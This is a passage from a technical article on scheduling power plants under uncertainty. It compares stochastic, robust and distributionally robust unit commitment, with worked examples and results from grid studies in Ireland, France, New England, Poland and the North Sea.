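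One remedy is importance sampling, which draws extreme cases more often and reduces their weights to correct for this. Another is to keep a reserve requirement alongside the scenarios. *Uncertainty management in the unit commitment problem* (2009) found that this combination was better than the traditional approach on both cost and reliability. De Mars (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning and Tree Search Methods for the Unit Commitment Problem*, explains that the requirement compensates for extremes that a small set of scenarios leaves out.

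### Reducing the number of scenarios

Scenario reduction replaces a large set of scenarios with a few that lead to nearly the same plan. In the usual procedure, a program keeps some scenarios and transfers the probability of each discarded one to the most similar scenario it kept. It chooses the set J of kept scenarios to make this total small:

```
Σ(i not in J)  π(i) · min(j in J) c(i,j)
```

The function c(i,j) measures how badly scenario j represents scenario i. The program starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the scenario that reduces the total most.

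The choice of c matters a great deal. A simple option is the squared difference in megawatts. If the program in the example may keep only one scenario, this measure selects the one with no excess, because it is by far the most common, and the resulting plan has no extra plant. Werner, Morales and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario Reduction for the Two-Stage Stochastic Unit Commitment Problem*, instead use the extra cost of having planned for j when i occurs. With the original $10,000 per MWh, this measure selects the 30 MW excess, for which the best plan is B alone, also the best plan overall. With the $50 million blackout, it selects the 60 MW excess. Werner and colleagues prove that the first scenario chosen this way is always the best single scenario in the sample.

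They tested the measure on a network with 24 nodes, 32 conventional generators and six wind farms. In many cases, five scenarios were enough to find a plan that cost only about 2% more than the best plan for all 200. However, 2% is more than most of the measured savings from stochastic optimisation, so an operator who used only five scenarios could lose the whole benefit. Calculating the measure for 200 scenarios also requires solving 200 separate unit commitment problems and nearly 40,000 dispatch problems.

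### Splitting the problem into parts

Once x is fixed, the scenarios are independent, so different processors can solve them at the same time. Takriti and colleagues already used a separable method that could run in parallel. Two common methods of this kind are Benders decomposition and progressive hedging.

Benders decomposition alternates between choosing a plan and checking what it would cost in each scenario. In the example with the original $10,000 per MWh, it works as follows:

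1. The solver starts with no information about recourse costs, so it commits no extra plant.
2. It evaluates this plan in every scenario. The expected recourse cost is $3,060, and since the chance of a shortage is 1.01%, each extra megawatt would initially save $101. This gives the first lower bound below.
3. With this bound, B alone looks cheapest, at $1,500.
4. The solver evaluates B in every scenario and finds an expected recourse cost of $10. One more megawatt would save only $1, which gives the second bound.
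5. With both bounds, B alone is still cheapest. The estimate is now $1,510, which equals the true expected cost, so the solver stops.

```
recourse cost ≥ 3,060 − 101·(50·yB + 20·yC)
recourse cost ≥    60 −   1·(50·yB + 20·yC)
```

The bounds are valid because each additional megawatt saves no more than the one before. This may not hold if the recourse includes switching on fast-start plants, which come in whole units, so the method then needs more complicated bounds.

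Progressive hedging begins by finding the best plan for each scenario separately. In the example, the best plan uses no extra plant in the first scenario, plant B in the second, and both plants in the third. The solver calculates the weighted average of these plans, then solves each scenario again with a penalty for departing from that average. It repeats this until all scenarios have the same plan.

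### Measured savings

Tuohy and colleagues simulated a year on a possible Irish grid for 2020, with 6,000 MW of wind power supplying about 34% of demand. They compared stochastic plans with deterministic plans that used the average forecast and carried extra reserve. Both drew on the same underlying forecasts. The stochastic plans cost about 0.25% less when the operator revised the schedule every hour and 0.9% less when the operator revised it every three hours. They also met reserve targets more often, although both methods failed to meet demand in one hour of the year.

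The lower figure is more reliable. The simulation assumed perfect forecasts until the next revision, so revising every three hours left out more of the uncertainty. The costs are also planned costs, which don't account for the remaining forecast errors. Even perfect forecasts for the whole period would have saved only 0.8% to 1.85%, so no scheduling method could have saved much more than that.

Other studies have found savings of similar size. De Mars reports 0.3% for a two-year simulation of Great Britain and 1.3% for a test system with 32 generators and random plant failures. Savings tend to grow with the amount of wind power. A fraction of a percent is a lot of money in this industry. De Mars cites an estimate that North American markets saved more than $1 billion a year by adopting mixed-integer programming for the deterministic problem.

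A frequently quoted figure of 1.16% concerns real-time dispatch, after operators have already committed the plants. Zhao, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2023), in *On the Viability of Stochastic Economic Dispatch for Real-Time Energy Market Clearing*, simulated the French grid at five-minute intervals for every day of 2018:

| Dispatch method | Average daily cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Current five minutes only | $23.79 million | none |
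| The same, with reserve for ramping | $23.62 million | 0.70% |
| One hour ahead, single forecast | $23.54 million | 1.04% |
| One hour ahead, ten scenarios | $23.51 million | 1.16% |
| Perfect forecast for the day | $23.42 million | 1.55% |

Most of the saving came from looking an hour ahead, which an operator can do with a single forecast. Using ten scenarios instead of one saved a further $30,000 a day, or 0.12 percentage points. On January 30, a difficult day with large forecast errors, the scenarios reduced the total cost by another 0.25%.

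None of these percentages includes much of the benefit of avoiding a rare disaster. In the French simulation, the operator could always import power at $1,000 per MWh, so load shedding was never necessary. The Irish study simulated a single year, which is unlikely to contain a once-in-27-years event. The results therefore mainly describe ordinary days. They also compare stochastic plans with deterministic plans, not robust ones.

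In *The Impacts of Stochastic Programming and Demand Response on Wind Integration*, Madaeni and Sioshansi found that getting customers to adjust their consumption reduced the cost of uncertain wind significantly more than stochastic optimisation did. Using both saved less than the sum of the separate savings, because a system that can adjust more easily later has less need for a careful first-stage plan.

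### Why operators have been slow to adopt it

The review *Stochastic Optimization for Unit Commitment* describes the move to stochastic methods as the next wave after mixed-integer programming. But Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no US grid operator used stochastic optimisation in production.

They attribute this largely to computing time. De Mars cites a study in which a problem with 12 scenarios took between ten and a thousand times as long to solve as a deterministic one. Tuohy and colleagues needed about eight days of computing, on hardware that is now very old, to simulate a year of hourly stochastic schedules for Ireland. That is little more than a minute per schedule, but Ireland's grid is small. On the largest US networks, even the deterministic problem can take longer than the 10 to 15 minutes an operator has to solve it.

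Prices are a separate obstacle, because the value of power differs between scenarios. If the operator in the original example commits B, extra power is worth nothing in the first two scenarios, since there is capacity to spare and the example ignores fuel. With a 60 MW excess, it is worth $10,000 per MWh. Plant B would earn nothing in 99.99% of such hours and $500,000 in each of the rest. Its average revenue would be $50, but it costs $1,500 to commit, and the operator would have to pay the difference outside the market. Researchers have proposed several pricing schemes for stochastic markets, and Zhao and colleagues left the choice among them open.

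The results can also be hard to explain. Two analysts who draw different samples from the same forecast may get different plans. In the example, 13% of samples lead to no extra plant. When a control-room engineer asks why a plant is starting, the reason may be a small improvement spread across dozens of scenarios rather than a single event.

### The prototype for MISO

Knueven and colleagues avoided some of these difficulties by applying the method closer to real time, when fewer decisions remain because the day-ahead market has already committed most units. MISO already had a deterministic tool with a three-hour horizon that ran every 15 minutes to advise operators on starting additional plants.

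The prototype also defines the first stage unusually, including only the decisions that the operator can't postpone until the next run, given how much notice each generator needs. All other commitments can differ between scenarios. For each run, the program draws 200 scenarios, reduces them to 40 and solves the problem by progressive hedging. If the plans for different scenarios still differ after ten rounds, the program commits every plant that at least one of them requires. On days with reserve shortages, this worked better than the alternatives that Knueven and colleagues tried. The rule is cautious and ignores how likely each scenario is, so in the hardest cases the final plan no longer strictly minimizes expected cost.

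They tested the prototype on 1,436 problems from 15 days in 2018 and 2019, each with about 1,200 generators. It solved all of them within the 15-minute limit, most in less than five minutes, and every plan was within 0.5% of the lowest possible cost. Production costs were typically about 0.01% higher than with the deterministic tool, but reserve violations were lower or unchanged on all 15 days. Violations of transmission limits increased on only one day, when the plans avoided reserve violations instead.

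The prototype therefore helped mostly with reliability, and mainly on days when the system was under stress. Knueven and colleagues had deliberately included such days, so the average benefit over a full year would probably be smaller. But operators had already dealt with some problems by hand in the historical data, which may have hidden part of the prototype's value. The tests also assumed that operators would follow every recommendation, although the tool is only advisory.

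### Faster solvers and learned estimates

Larger problems have become manageable too. *State-of-the-Art Techniques for Large-Scale Stochastic Unit Commitment*, a presentation from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, reports solving problems with hundreds of scenarios on large networks, using open-source software and a synthetic model of the Texas grid. In the French study, a faster version of Benders decomposition solved 99.77% of the stochastic dispatch problems on a 6,708-node network within five minutes.

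Some researchers have recently used neural networks to estimate recourse costs in unit commitment, a technique already applied to other stochastic problems. In *Neural Two-Stage Stochastic Optimization for Solving Unit Commitment Problem*, Shao, Qin and Yu (2025) train one network to summarize any number of scenarios as a short list of numbers. A second network uses this list and a proposed commitment to predict the expected recourse cost. They write the second network into the scheduling problem as constraints, so the problem stays the same size however many scenarios there are. On test systems with up to 118 nodes, the plans cost less than 1% more than the best ones, and the method was usually more than 100 times faster than conventional solvers.

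A learned estimate can be wrong, however. If the network underestimates the cost of a plan, the solver will choose that plan, and a check will reveal the mistake. Overestimating the cost of a good plan is harder to detect because the solver will avoid the plan and nobody will check it. Fusco, Lodi and Marla (2026), in *Learning to Solve Two-Stage Stochastic Unit Commitment Problems with Quality Guarantees*, address this by letting the solver override the network's estimate at a penalty. They then evaluate each proposed plan exactly and add Benders bounds until they can prove that no better plan exists for the given scenarios.

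Without this correction, a standard neural network produced plans for one 30-node grid that cost 9% to 14% more than the best ones. With it, Fusco and colleagues found the best plan in every test. When the recourse included fast-start plants, they did so up to 214 times faster than by solving the full problem directly. But preparing the data and training the neural network took up to about 48 hours for the largest system, which had only 118 nodes.

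The proof also covers only the sampled scenarios, of which there were at most 100. In these tests, as in those of *A Neural Column-and-Constraint Generation Method for Solving Two-Stage Stochastic Unit Commitment* (2025), random demand ranged from 70% to 100% of its reference level, so no scenario included a rare, extreme excess of demand. An operator who wants protection against such an event still has to add it to the scenarios and choose its probability.

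## Guarding against the worst case within a chosen range

In the one-hour example, adding plant C to plant B lowers the expected cost only if the chance of a 60 MW excess is above 2%. An operator may have no good way to tell whether it is. Adaptive robust optimisation removes probabilities from the problem. The operator specifies an uncertainty set, the range of outcomes the plan must handle. The solver then finds the plan with the lowest worst-case cost over that set, assuming the best recourse in each outcome.

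### Three nested decisions

Let U be the uncertainty set and y the recourse, which consists of plant outputs and any load shedding. Y(x,d) contains every recourse that is physically possible under plan x when demand is d, and q(y) is the cost of recourse. The problem is then

```
minimise over x    K(x) + [ maximum over d in U of Q(x,d) ]

where    Q(x,d) = minimum over y in Y(x,d) of q(y)
```

In *Scheduling Electricity Production Units to Mitigate Severe Weather Impact*, Dai, Conejo and Qiu (2026) explain the three levels as a sequence. First, the operator commits plants. Then an imaginary opponent who knows the plan picks the most expensive outcome in U. Finally, the operator responds to that outcome as cheaply as possible. Real weather doesn't depend on the operator's plan, but a plan that can handle the opponent's choice can handle every other outcome in U at no greater cost.

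The word "adaptive" refers to the third level. Without that level, the operator would have to fix every plant's output before knowing demand. *Multistage Adaptive Robust Optimization for the Unit Commitment Problem* (Lorca, Sun and colleagues, 2014) notes that this would be impossible, because supply must equal demand and fixed outputs can match only one level of total demand.

### The budget of uncertainty

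The simplest uncertainty set gives each load a range and lets all of them reach their upper limits at once. On a large grid, planning for this would be extremely expensive. The usual alternative is to add a budget of uncertainty, Γ, which limits how much can go wrong at the same time. For a single hour, the set is

```
d(n) = D(n) + h(n)·z(n)      with  −1 ≤ z(n) ≤ 1

Σn |z(n)| ≤ Γ
```

Here D(n) is the forecast at node n, h(n) is the largest deviation the operator considers possible there, and z(n) is the fraction of that deviation that occurs. With Γ = 0, every load equals its forecast and the model is deterministic. With Γ = 2, two loads can reach their limits, or four can deviate by half their maximum. When Γ equals the number of loads, all of them can reach their limits at the same time.

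In the one-hour example, each of the four districts can exceed its forecast by up to 15 MW, so the largest total excess is 15·Γ. With unserved energy at $10,000 per MWh, the worst-case costs are:

| Γ | Largest excess | No extra plant | C only | B only | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 MW | $0 | $2,000 | $1,500 | $3,500 |
| 1 | 15 MW | $150,000 | $2,000 | $1,500 | $3,500 |
| 2 | 30 MW | $300,000 | $102,000 | $1,500 | $3,500 |
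| 3 | 45 MW | $450,000 | $252,000 | $1,500 | $3,500 |
| 4 | 60 MW | $600,000 | $402,000 | $101,500 | $3,500 |

With Γ = 2, the operator commits B alone, as it does under the 30 MW reserve rule and stochastic optimisation. With Γ = 4, the operator commits both plants. The plan changes at about Γ = 3.35, because the worst-case excess is then more than the 50 MW that B can supply.

The value of lost load matters much less here than in stochastic optimisation. With Γ = 4, adding plant C to B is worthwhile whenever unserved energy costs more than $200 per MWh, which is far below any estimate in use. Whether the operator pays for C therefore depends only on the choice of Γ.

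### Why a small budget can be enough

If forecast errors at different loads are independent, some are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel. Suppose there are N loads, and the error at each has an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. Then

```
standard deviation of the total error  =  σ·√N

largest total error in the set         =  h·Γ
```

The total error therefore grows with the square root of N, and so does the budget needed to cover it. For example, if 174 loads each have an error that is equally likely to fall anywhere between −10 and +10 MW, the standard deviation of the total is only about 76 MW, whereas the excess would be 1,740 MW if all of them reached +10 MW together. A budget of 13, which is about the square root of 174, covers an excess of 130 MW, and the total is higher than that about 4% of the time. Doubling the budget to 26 reduces this to about 0.03%.

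The operator doesn't even need to know the shape of the distribution. If the errors are independent, average zero and stay within their ranges, a standard inequality gives

```
P( total error > h·Γ )  ≤  exp( −Γ² / 2N )
```

For N = 174 and Γ = 40, the bound is 1%, so a budget of less than a quarter of the maximum is enough in at least 99% of hours, whatever the distribution.

This argument assumes that errors are independent, and a heat wave that raises every load at once would make a budget of 13 far too small. Researchers have therefore built uncertainty sets that account for correlated errors. Lorca and Sun (2016), in *Multistage Robust Unit Commitment with Dynamic Uncertainty Sets and Energy Storage*, model how wind and solar output are related across sites and hours. *Risk-Aware Security-Constrained Unit Commitment* (2023) derives a set from the main patterns of variation in New York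 data.

### Finding the scenario that does the most damage

A solver can't check every outcome in U because there are infinitely many. When recourse involves only continuous choices, such as plant output, the worst outcome always lies at a corner of the set. But there are still far too many corners to check, about 10²³ for a single hour with 174 loads and a budget of 13.

Column-and-constraint generation avoids this by building a short list of damaging scenarios. It alternates between two problems. The first, known as the master problem, finds the best plan for the scenarios on the list:

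```
minimise    K(x) + η

subject to  η ≥ q(y(j))   and   y(j) in Y(x, d(j))   for every listed scenario j
```

The variable η is the highest recourse cost over the list. The second problem takes the resulting plan and searches all of U for the scenario that makes it most expensive. In the example with Γ = 4, the method works as follows:

1. The list contains only the forecast, so the master problem commits no extra plant, at a cost of $0.
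2. The search finds that an excess of 15 MW in all four districts would cost this plan $600,000.
3. The solver adds that scenario to the list. The cheapest plan is now B and C, at $3,500.
4. The search finds no scenario in which this plan costs more than $3,500, so the solver stops.

The master problem considers only some of the scenarios, so its cost is a lower bound on the cost of the best robust plan. The worst-case cost of any actual plan is an upper bound. When the two bounds are equal, that plan is the best one for the whole set of scenarios.

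In column-and-constraint generation, each new scenario adds its own recourse variables (columns) and constraints to the master problem, hence the name. Mahmutoğulları and Ergun (2026) report in *Adaptive Robust Optimisation for Frequency-Constrained Market Clearing Problem* that Benders decomposition, which adds only a bound on the recourse cost, generally converges more slowly. In their simulations of the North Sea region, column-and-constraint generation usually finished in fewer than ten rounds. Van Caelenberg and colleagues used the same kind of search to construct their reserve scenarios.

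The search for the most damaging scenario is the difficult step because it contains a minimization inside a maximization. The usual solution replaces the inner problem with its dual, an equivalent maximization over the prices of extra power and line capacity. The solver can then optimize over scenarios and prices together. This method doesn't allow on-or-off decisions after demand is known, so the standard model leaves out the option of starting a fast turbine at that point. It therefore underestimates how well a real operator could respond, and may commit more plants in advance than necessary.

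The guarantee also depends on the search finding the true worst case. If the search stops early with a less damaging scenario, the method can accept a plan whose worst case is worse than calculated. Mahmutoğulları and Ergun limited each search to ten minutes and used the most damaging scenario found by then, although they report that all their final plans were optimal.

### N-K security as a special case

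The N-K rule has the same structure, with failed components in place of high loads. Let z(k) equal 1 if component k fails and 0 if it doesn't. The uncertainty set is

```
Σk z(k) ≤ K      with every z(k) equal to 0 or 1
```

A failed plant produces no power and a failed line carries none. If the operator also rules out load shedding, the robust plan is the cheapest one that meets demand despite any K failures. The N-1 rule is the case K = 1, so operators who follow it already plan for the worst case within a chosen range. Street, Arroyo Sánchez and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness*, argue for robust scheduling in systems with a lot of renewable power, such as those of Brazil and Spain, and emphasize that it fits security criteria used in practice.

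Scenario search is especially useful when K is greater than 1. A system with 312 generators has 312 possible single failures, 48,516 pairs and about five million triples. Column-and-constraint generation can find the few combinations that matter without listing the rest.

A limit on the number of failures doesn't always describe the danger well. Dai and colleagues note that Hurricane Ida in 2021 brought down all eight transmission lines supplying New Orleans. To include that event, an operator would need K = 8, but the set would also include every other combination of eight lines, most of which no storm would ever cause. Dai and colleagues instead build the set from possible hurricane tracks, each with a list of the lines it would disable. The set can then include a storm that disables many lines without requiring the plan to withstand unrelated failures in distant places. Their model uses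 the tracks to decide which slow-starting plants should already be running when the storm arrives.

### The New England experiment

The best-known test of robust unit commitment used New England's power system. ISO New England, which runs the grid in six states, developed the method with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Georgia Tech, and they published the results in 2013.

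The system had 312 generating units, 174 uncertain loads and 2,816 nodes. Using market data from a normal winter day, the team compared the robust method with a reserve rule. The rule used the forecast loads but raised the system-wide reserve requirement in proportion to the possible variation in load, so a larger budget meant more reserve. The team simulated dispatch for each plan with 1,000 random sets of loads from a normal distribution and 1,000 from a uniform distribution, applying a penalty of $5,000 per MWh for energy shortages, reserve shortages and overloaded lines.

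The comparison depended strongly on the budget. When the team varied it from zero to 174, the robust plans always had lower average dispatch costs, by up to 2.7%. But they generally committed more plants, so they saved at most 1.19% of total cost. The robust plans did better when the team kept the budget near the square root of 174, saving between 0.34% and 5.48% of total cost, or $64,100 to $1.08 million for the day.

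The team repeated the experiment with larger variations in load. With normally distributed loads, the main results were:

| | Smaller variation | Larger variation |
|---|---|---|
| Largest reported saving in dispatch cost | 6.96% | 12.3% |
| Largest reported saving in total cost | 5.48% | 9.8% |
| Standard deviation of dispatch cost, reserve rule compared with robust | 8 to 14 times as high | 7 to 18 times as high |

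The standard deviations differed because plans based on the reserve rule sometimes ran short of energy or reserve, or overloaded a line, and incurred large penalties. With the smaller variation, the robust plans incurred no penalties, even though some of the simulated loads fell outside the uncertainty set. With the larger variation and a high budget, the system didn't have enough reserve to meet the reserve rule's requirement. Total costs under the reserve rule rose to as much as $61 million, while those of the robust plans stayed between $19 million and $23 million.

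The robust plans were also less sensitive to the distribution of the loads. Switching the load distribution from normal to uniform changed their average dispatch cost by less than 0.1%, compared with 1.0% to 2.2% for the reserve rule. This helps an operator who doesn't know which distribution is right.

The experiment has several limits. The loads varied independently, which is when a small budget works best. The uncertainty set contained no generator failures, so the team kept a basic reserve requirement to cover them. The day was also easy, with average capacity of 31,929 MW against average forecast load of 16,232 MW. The team compared the robust method only with a system-wide reserve rule, not with stochastic optimisation or with reserve rules that account for location. The 5.48% figure therefore doesn't show that planning for the worst case is better than minimising expected cost.

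The robust model was also slow to solve, taking 6.14 hours on average on a laptop of the time, compared with 1.65 hours for the reserve rule. Looser tolerances reduced this to 1.46 hours and raised the worst-case cost by only 0.17%. The team designed the method for the reliability check after the day-ahead market, when the operator commits additional plants if necessary. The market would still set prices in the usual way, which avoids some of the pricing problems of stochastic scheduling.

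### What operators don't know during the day

The New England experiment used a two-stage model, in which the operator commits plants, then learns the loads for all 24 hours before dispatching them. In reality, an operator setting output at noon doesn't know what demand will be at six. Lorca and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the New England study, showed that assuming this knowledge can make a plan look safe when it is impossible to carry out.

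Their example has two places, A and B, each with a generator producing 12 units of power. Each generator can change its output by at most 1 unit per hour, and the line between A and B can carry 1 unit. In the first hour, each place needs 12 units. In the second, they need 25 in total, but each may need anywhere from 10 to 15.

An operator who knew in advance that A would need 15 would raise A's output to 13 in the first hour and 14 in the second, and bring in the last unit over the line. If B were going to need 15, the operator would do the same at B. The plan works in every case under the two-stage model because the model assumes this foresight.

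A real operator has to set production for the first hour before knowing which place will need more, and no choice protects both. If A produces 12 or less in the first hour, it can reach at most 13 in the second, and the line can raise its supply to only 14. If A produces more than 12, B must produce less than 12 and has the same problem.

In a multistage model, output in each hour can depend only on what has happened so far. This makes no difference if plants can change output quickly enough, but it matters when ramp rates are tight. The full multistage problem is too hard to solve, so Lorca and colleagues restricted dispatch to a simple rule:

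```
p(g,t) = a(g,t) + b(g,t) · (total load in hour t)
```

The model sets a and b in advance. A plant with b = 0.02 produces 2 MW more for every 100 MW increase in total load, and the values of b for all plants add up to 1. Even with this simplification, plans for a Polish network with 2,736 nodes had a worst-case cost within 1% of the lowest possible wherever the method found a solution.

Lorca and colleagues then tested two-stage plans under realistic dispatch. For the largest uncertainty set, the worst-case cost on the Polish network was 25.7% higher than with multistage plans, including $2.7 million in penalties. They removed most of the difference by preparing the two-stage plan for the largest set but testing it on smaller ones, where its worst-case cost was only 0.66% to 1.35% higher.

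They also simulated 1,000 days with random, independent loads. At the setting with the lowest average cost for each method, the results were:

| Method | Average daily cost | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Multistage robust | $9.32 million | $16,000 |
| Two-stage robust | $9.36 million | $46,000 |
| Forecast with 20% reserve | $9.41 million | $92,000 |

The multistage plans saved 0.46% compared with the two-stage plans and 0.95% compared with the reserve rule. Part of the saving may come from better dispatch, because the simulation also used the multistage rule to keep enough ramping capability for the next hour, while the other two methods relied on ordinary forecasts during the day.

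When Lorca and colleagues added 140 wind farms, the multistage plans cost 1.14% less than the two-stage plans and 24.5% less than the reserve rule. The 24.5% probably exaggerates the advantage, because the cost of the reserve rule was still falling when the reserve reached 30%, the highest level they tested. Solving the multistage model for the Polish network took two to four hours on a laptop, while the operators Vyas and colleagues describe have 10 to 15 minutes.

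### Wind limits in New England

New England has used robust optimisation in practice, but to control wind farms in real time. Until 2016, the grid operator couldn't send these plants electronic instructions, so control-room staff had to order them manually to reduce output when transmission lines were too full. ISO New England's *ISO-NE incorporates wind-powered resources into real-time dispatch* (2016) describes the system that replaced this procedure on May 25 of that year. The system sends each wind farm a do-not-exceed limit every five minutes. ISO New England (2016) told plant owners that they could produce any amount between zero and the limit, and could exceed it only temporarily while reducing output to meet a new, lower limit.

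In robust unit commitment, the operator chooses a range of outcomes and looks for a plan that can handle it. To calculate do-not-exceed limits, the operator takes the plants that are already on and looks for the range of wind output they can handle. *An evaluation of algorithms to solve for do-not-exceed limits for renewable resources* formulates this as a two-stage robust problem, in which the system must have a feasible way to adjust to every level of wind within the limits.

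A robust commitment offers no guarantee if demand leaves the uncertainty set, and the operator can't order demand to stay inside it. But the operator can enforce an upper limit on wind power, because a wind farm can reduce its output. ISO New England was still using the method in March 2023, when its *Change to Use of Wind High Limit in DNE Dispatch* (2023) notified wind farms of further improvements.

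### The North Sea study

Mahmutoğulları and Ergun applied robust unit commitment to a much larger system. Their model covers eight countries around the North Sea and has 3,945 generators, 1,767 loads and five planned offshore wind hubs with a total capacity of 29.5 gigawatts. High-voltage direct-current lines connect the hubs to the shore and to each other through converter stations. If a converter fails, every line attached to it stops carrying power.

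The model has a separate budget for each kind of uncertainty. One converter may fail (an N-1 rule). All wind and solar plants may fall short together, because a single weather system can affect the whole region. Between 0% and 15% of loads may exceed their forecasts. The damage from a converter failure depends on the plan, since the system loses whatever power the operator had scheduled on its lines.

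Mahmutoğulları and Ergun compared robust plans with deterministic ones in the worst cases the model identified. When the uncertainty set included wind and solar output, the deterministic plans cost 37% to 76% more. This is a weak test of current practice because the deterministic plans held no reserve, unlike any real operator's, and the study didn't measure average costs on ordinary days. It also solved each hour separately and so ignored ramp rates and minimum running times.

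Mahmutoğulları and Ergun compared two market designs for offshore hubs. Under the first, each hub belongs to the price zone of the nearest country. Under the second, each hub has its own zone. The market model includes power flows between zones but not inside them, so under the first design it can't represent the lines from a hub to its home country. Both designs were tested against the same converter failure in each hour of a December day and a June day. Under the first design, the market bought no reserve in any hour, because the failure had no effect in its model of the network. Under the second, it bought reserve, and the total cost was 4.5% lower in December and 3.6% lower in June. Including a failure in the uncertainty set therefore doesn't protect the grid if the model leaves out the lines through which the failure affects it.

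### Is planning for the worst case too cautious?

The usual objection to robust optimisation is that it leads to too much spending on rare events. The one-hour example supports this objection, because with Γ = 4 the operator pays for plant C however unlikely a 60 MW excess is.

The size of the loss can reverse this conclusion. In the earlier case where any shortage causes a $50 million blackout, the robust plan for Γ = 4 also has the lowest expected cost. Planning for the worst case is therefore less wasteful when a small shortage can bring down the whole system than when the operator can shed a few megawatts in an orderly way.

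Defenders of the method also point out that the operator can choose a smaller set. The New England team argued that its savings contradicted the general impression that robust optimisation is always conservative. This is a good reply to the claim that robust plans must cost more on average. But the team used a law of probability to guide its choice of budget, and measured average cost on simulated loads. An operator who follows this advice still relies on probabilities, though less detailed ones.

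The multistage simulations with wind power show what happens when the set is too small or too large. Lorca and colleagues used their own scale for its size, which also widens the range of each load, so the numbers aren't comparable with Γ above:

| Size of the set | Average daily cost | Average penalties per day | Frequency of penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $11.08 million | $2,762,000 | 18.8% |
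| 0.5 | $9.51 million | $1,163,000 | 14.2% |
| 1 | $8.52 million | $123,000 | 1.95% |
| 1.5 | $8.57 million | $69,000 | 0.48% |
| 2 | $8.64 million | $24,000 | 0.15% |
| 3 | $9.41 million | $0 | 0.00% |

The smallest set was by far the most expensive, because the system often ran short. The cheapest had a size of 1. Above that size, the operator spends more on plants and fuel than it saves in penalties, which were $5,000 per megawatt-hour. Increasing the size from 1 to 2 costs about $11,000 for each megawatt-hour of violation avoided. This is close to the $10,000 at which MISO prices lost load, so a cautious operator could defend it. Going from 2 to 3 costs about $164,000 per megawatt-hour, more than four times MISO's system-wide estimate of $36,889. These figures are rough, because some of the violations are overloaded lines instead of lost load. The simulation also used only one year of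 wind data, so it can't show how much the largest set would save in a once-in-30-years storm.

A large set can make the plan itself harmful. When Mahmutoğulları and Ergun allowed 15% of loads to exceed their forecasts, the day-ahead plan for the design with separate offshore zones included load shedding. The plan committed to disconnecting customers to reduce the cost of a worst case that would probably not happen. The model used a value of only €1,000 per MWh for lost load, which made shedding more attractive than it would be at MISO's price.

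Even with a smaller set, the solver compares plans only by their worst-case cost, without regard to their cost on the ordinary days that make up most of the year. If two plans have the same worst-case cost, it may select the one that costs more on every other day. Lorca and colleagues mention a hybrid method by Zhao and Guan that weights the expected cost against the worst-case cost. In the one-hour example with unserved energy at $10,000 per MWh, B alone has an expected cost of $1,510 and a worst-case cost of $101,500 with Γ = 4, while B and C together cost $3,500 in every case. The operator would commit both plants once the worst case had a weight of about 2%. Choosing that weight is much like choosing a probability for the worst case, which the operator had hoped to avoid.

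## Allowing for mistaken probabilities

Stochastic optimisation treats the operator's probabilities as exact, while robust optimisation uses none. Most operators are between these cases, with a few years of records that show how often ordinary forecast errors occur but give little information about rare ones. Several methods use such records while allowing for error in the probabilities estimated from them.

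### A thousand days without a 60 MW excess

Suppose the operator in the one-hour example has records for that hour on 1,000 independent days. Demand exceeded its forecast by 30 MW on ten of them and matched it on the others. A 60 MW excess has never occurred, but it may still be possible. If its probability is p, the chance of 1,000 days without one is

```
(1 − p)^1000
```

This falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. The operator can therefore be 95% confident that p is below about 0.3%, but can't tell where between zero and 0.3% it lies.

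Plant B is worth its price for the 30 MW excesses alone. With B on, a 60 MW excess still leaves 10 MW unserved, and the operator has to decide whether to pay $2,000 for plant C to prevent this:

| | Unserved energy costs $10,000 per MWh | Any shortage causes a $50 million blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Loss that C prevents | $100,000 | $50 million |
| C pays if p is above | 2% | 0.004% |
| Values of p that fit the records | 0% to 0.3% | 0% to 0.3% |

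In the first case, C is a waste of money at every value of p that fits the records, so the operator doesn't need a better estimate. In the second case, the operator can't tell from the records whether C is worth the money. The operator would need about 75,000 days (205 years) without such an excess to rule out a probability above 0.004% with the same confidence.

The possible mistakes in the second case are very unequal, however. Committing C wastes $2,000 if p is zero, while leaving it off adds $150,000 to the expected cost if p is 0.3%. This is a good reason to commit C even though p may well be below 0.004%.

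The calculation assumes the days are independent. A thousand days is less than three years, so if a 60 MW excess happens only in an exceptionally hot summer, the operator has about three independent observations.

### The worst of the plausible distributions

Distributionally robust optimisation turns this reasoning into a scheduling method. It chooses the plan with the lowest expected cost under the worst of a set of plausible probability distributions. If A is that set, called the ambiguity set, the problem is

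```
minimise over x    K(x) + [ maximum over P in A of E_P[ Q(x,d) ] ]
```

Here P is a probability distribution for demand, and E_P is the average under P. The imaginary opponent from robust optimisation now chooses P, and demand is then drawn at random from it.

*Data-Driven Two-Stage Distributionally Robust Dispatch of Multi-Energy Microgrid* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) points out that the two earlier methods are the extreme cases. If A contains only one distribution, the opponent has no choice and the problem is stochastic optimisation. If A contains every distribution on the range of possible outcomes, the opponent can put all the probability on the most expensive outcome, and the problem is robust optimisation.

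### Known mean and variance

One common ambiguity set contains every distribution with a given mean and variance. It goes back to Herbert Scarf's study of how many papers a newspaper seller should stock when the seller knows only the mean and variance of demand.

These two numbers are enough to limit the chance of an extreme event. If the excess e has mean m and variance σ², then

```
P( e ≥ m + k )  ≤  σ² / (σ² + k²)
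```

In the 1,000 days of records, the mean excess is 0.3 MW and the variance is 8.91. With k = 59.7, the chance of a 60 MW excess is at most 0.25%, close to the 0.3% found by counting days.

But this agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the variance was estimated from records that contain no 60 MW excess. If such an excess had a probability of 0.3%, the true variance would be more than twice the estimate. *A Distributionally Robust Self-Scheduling Under Price Uncertainty Based on CVaR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) therefore allows the true mean and covariance to differ from their estimates, with a separate parameter limiting each difference. Sets of distributions defined this way usually lead to semidefinite programs, which take a lot of time and computing power to solve at large scale.

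### Distance from the data

Another common set contains every distribution within a certain distance of the recorded one. The distance is usually the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. Work here means the amount of probability moved times how far it moves. For example, moving 0.3% of the probability from a 30 MW excess to a 60 MW excess takes 0.003 × 30 = 0.09 MW of work.

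The operator chooses a radius, the greatest distance allowed. If the excess can only be 0, 30 or 60 MW, the worst-case expected costs are:

| Radius | Highest p in the set | B alone, $10,000 per MWh | B alone, $50 million blackout | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 MW | 0% | $1,500 | $1,500 | $3,500 |
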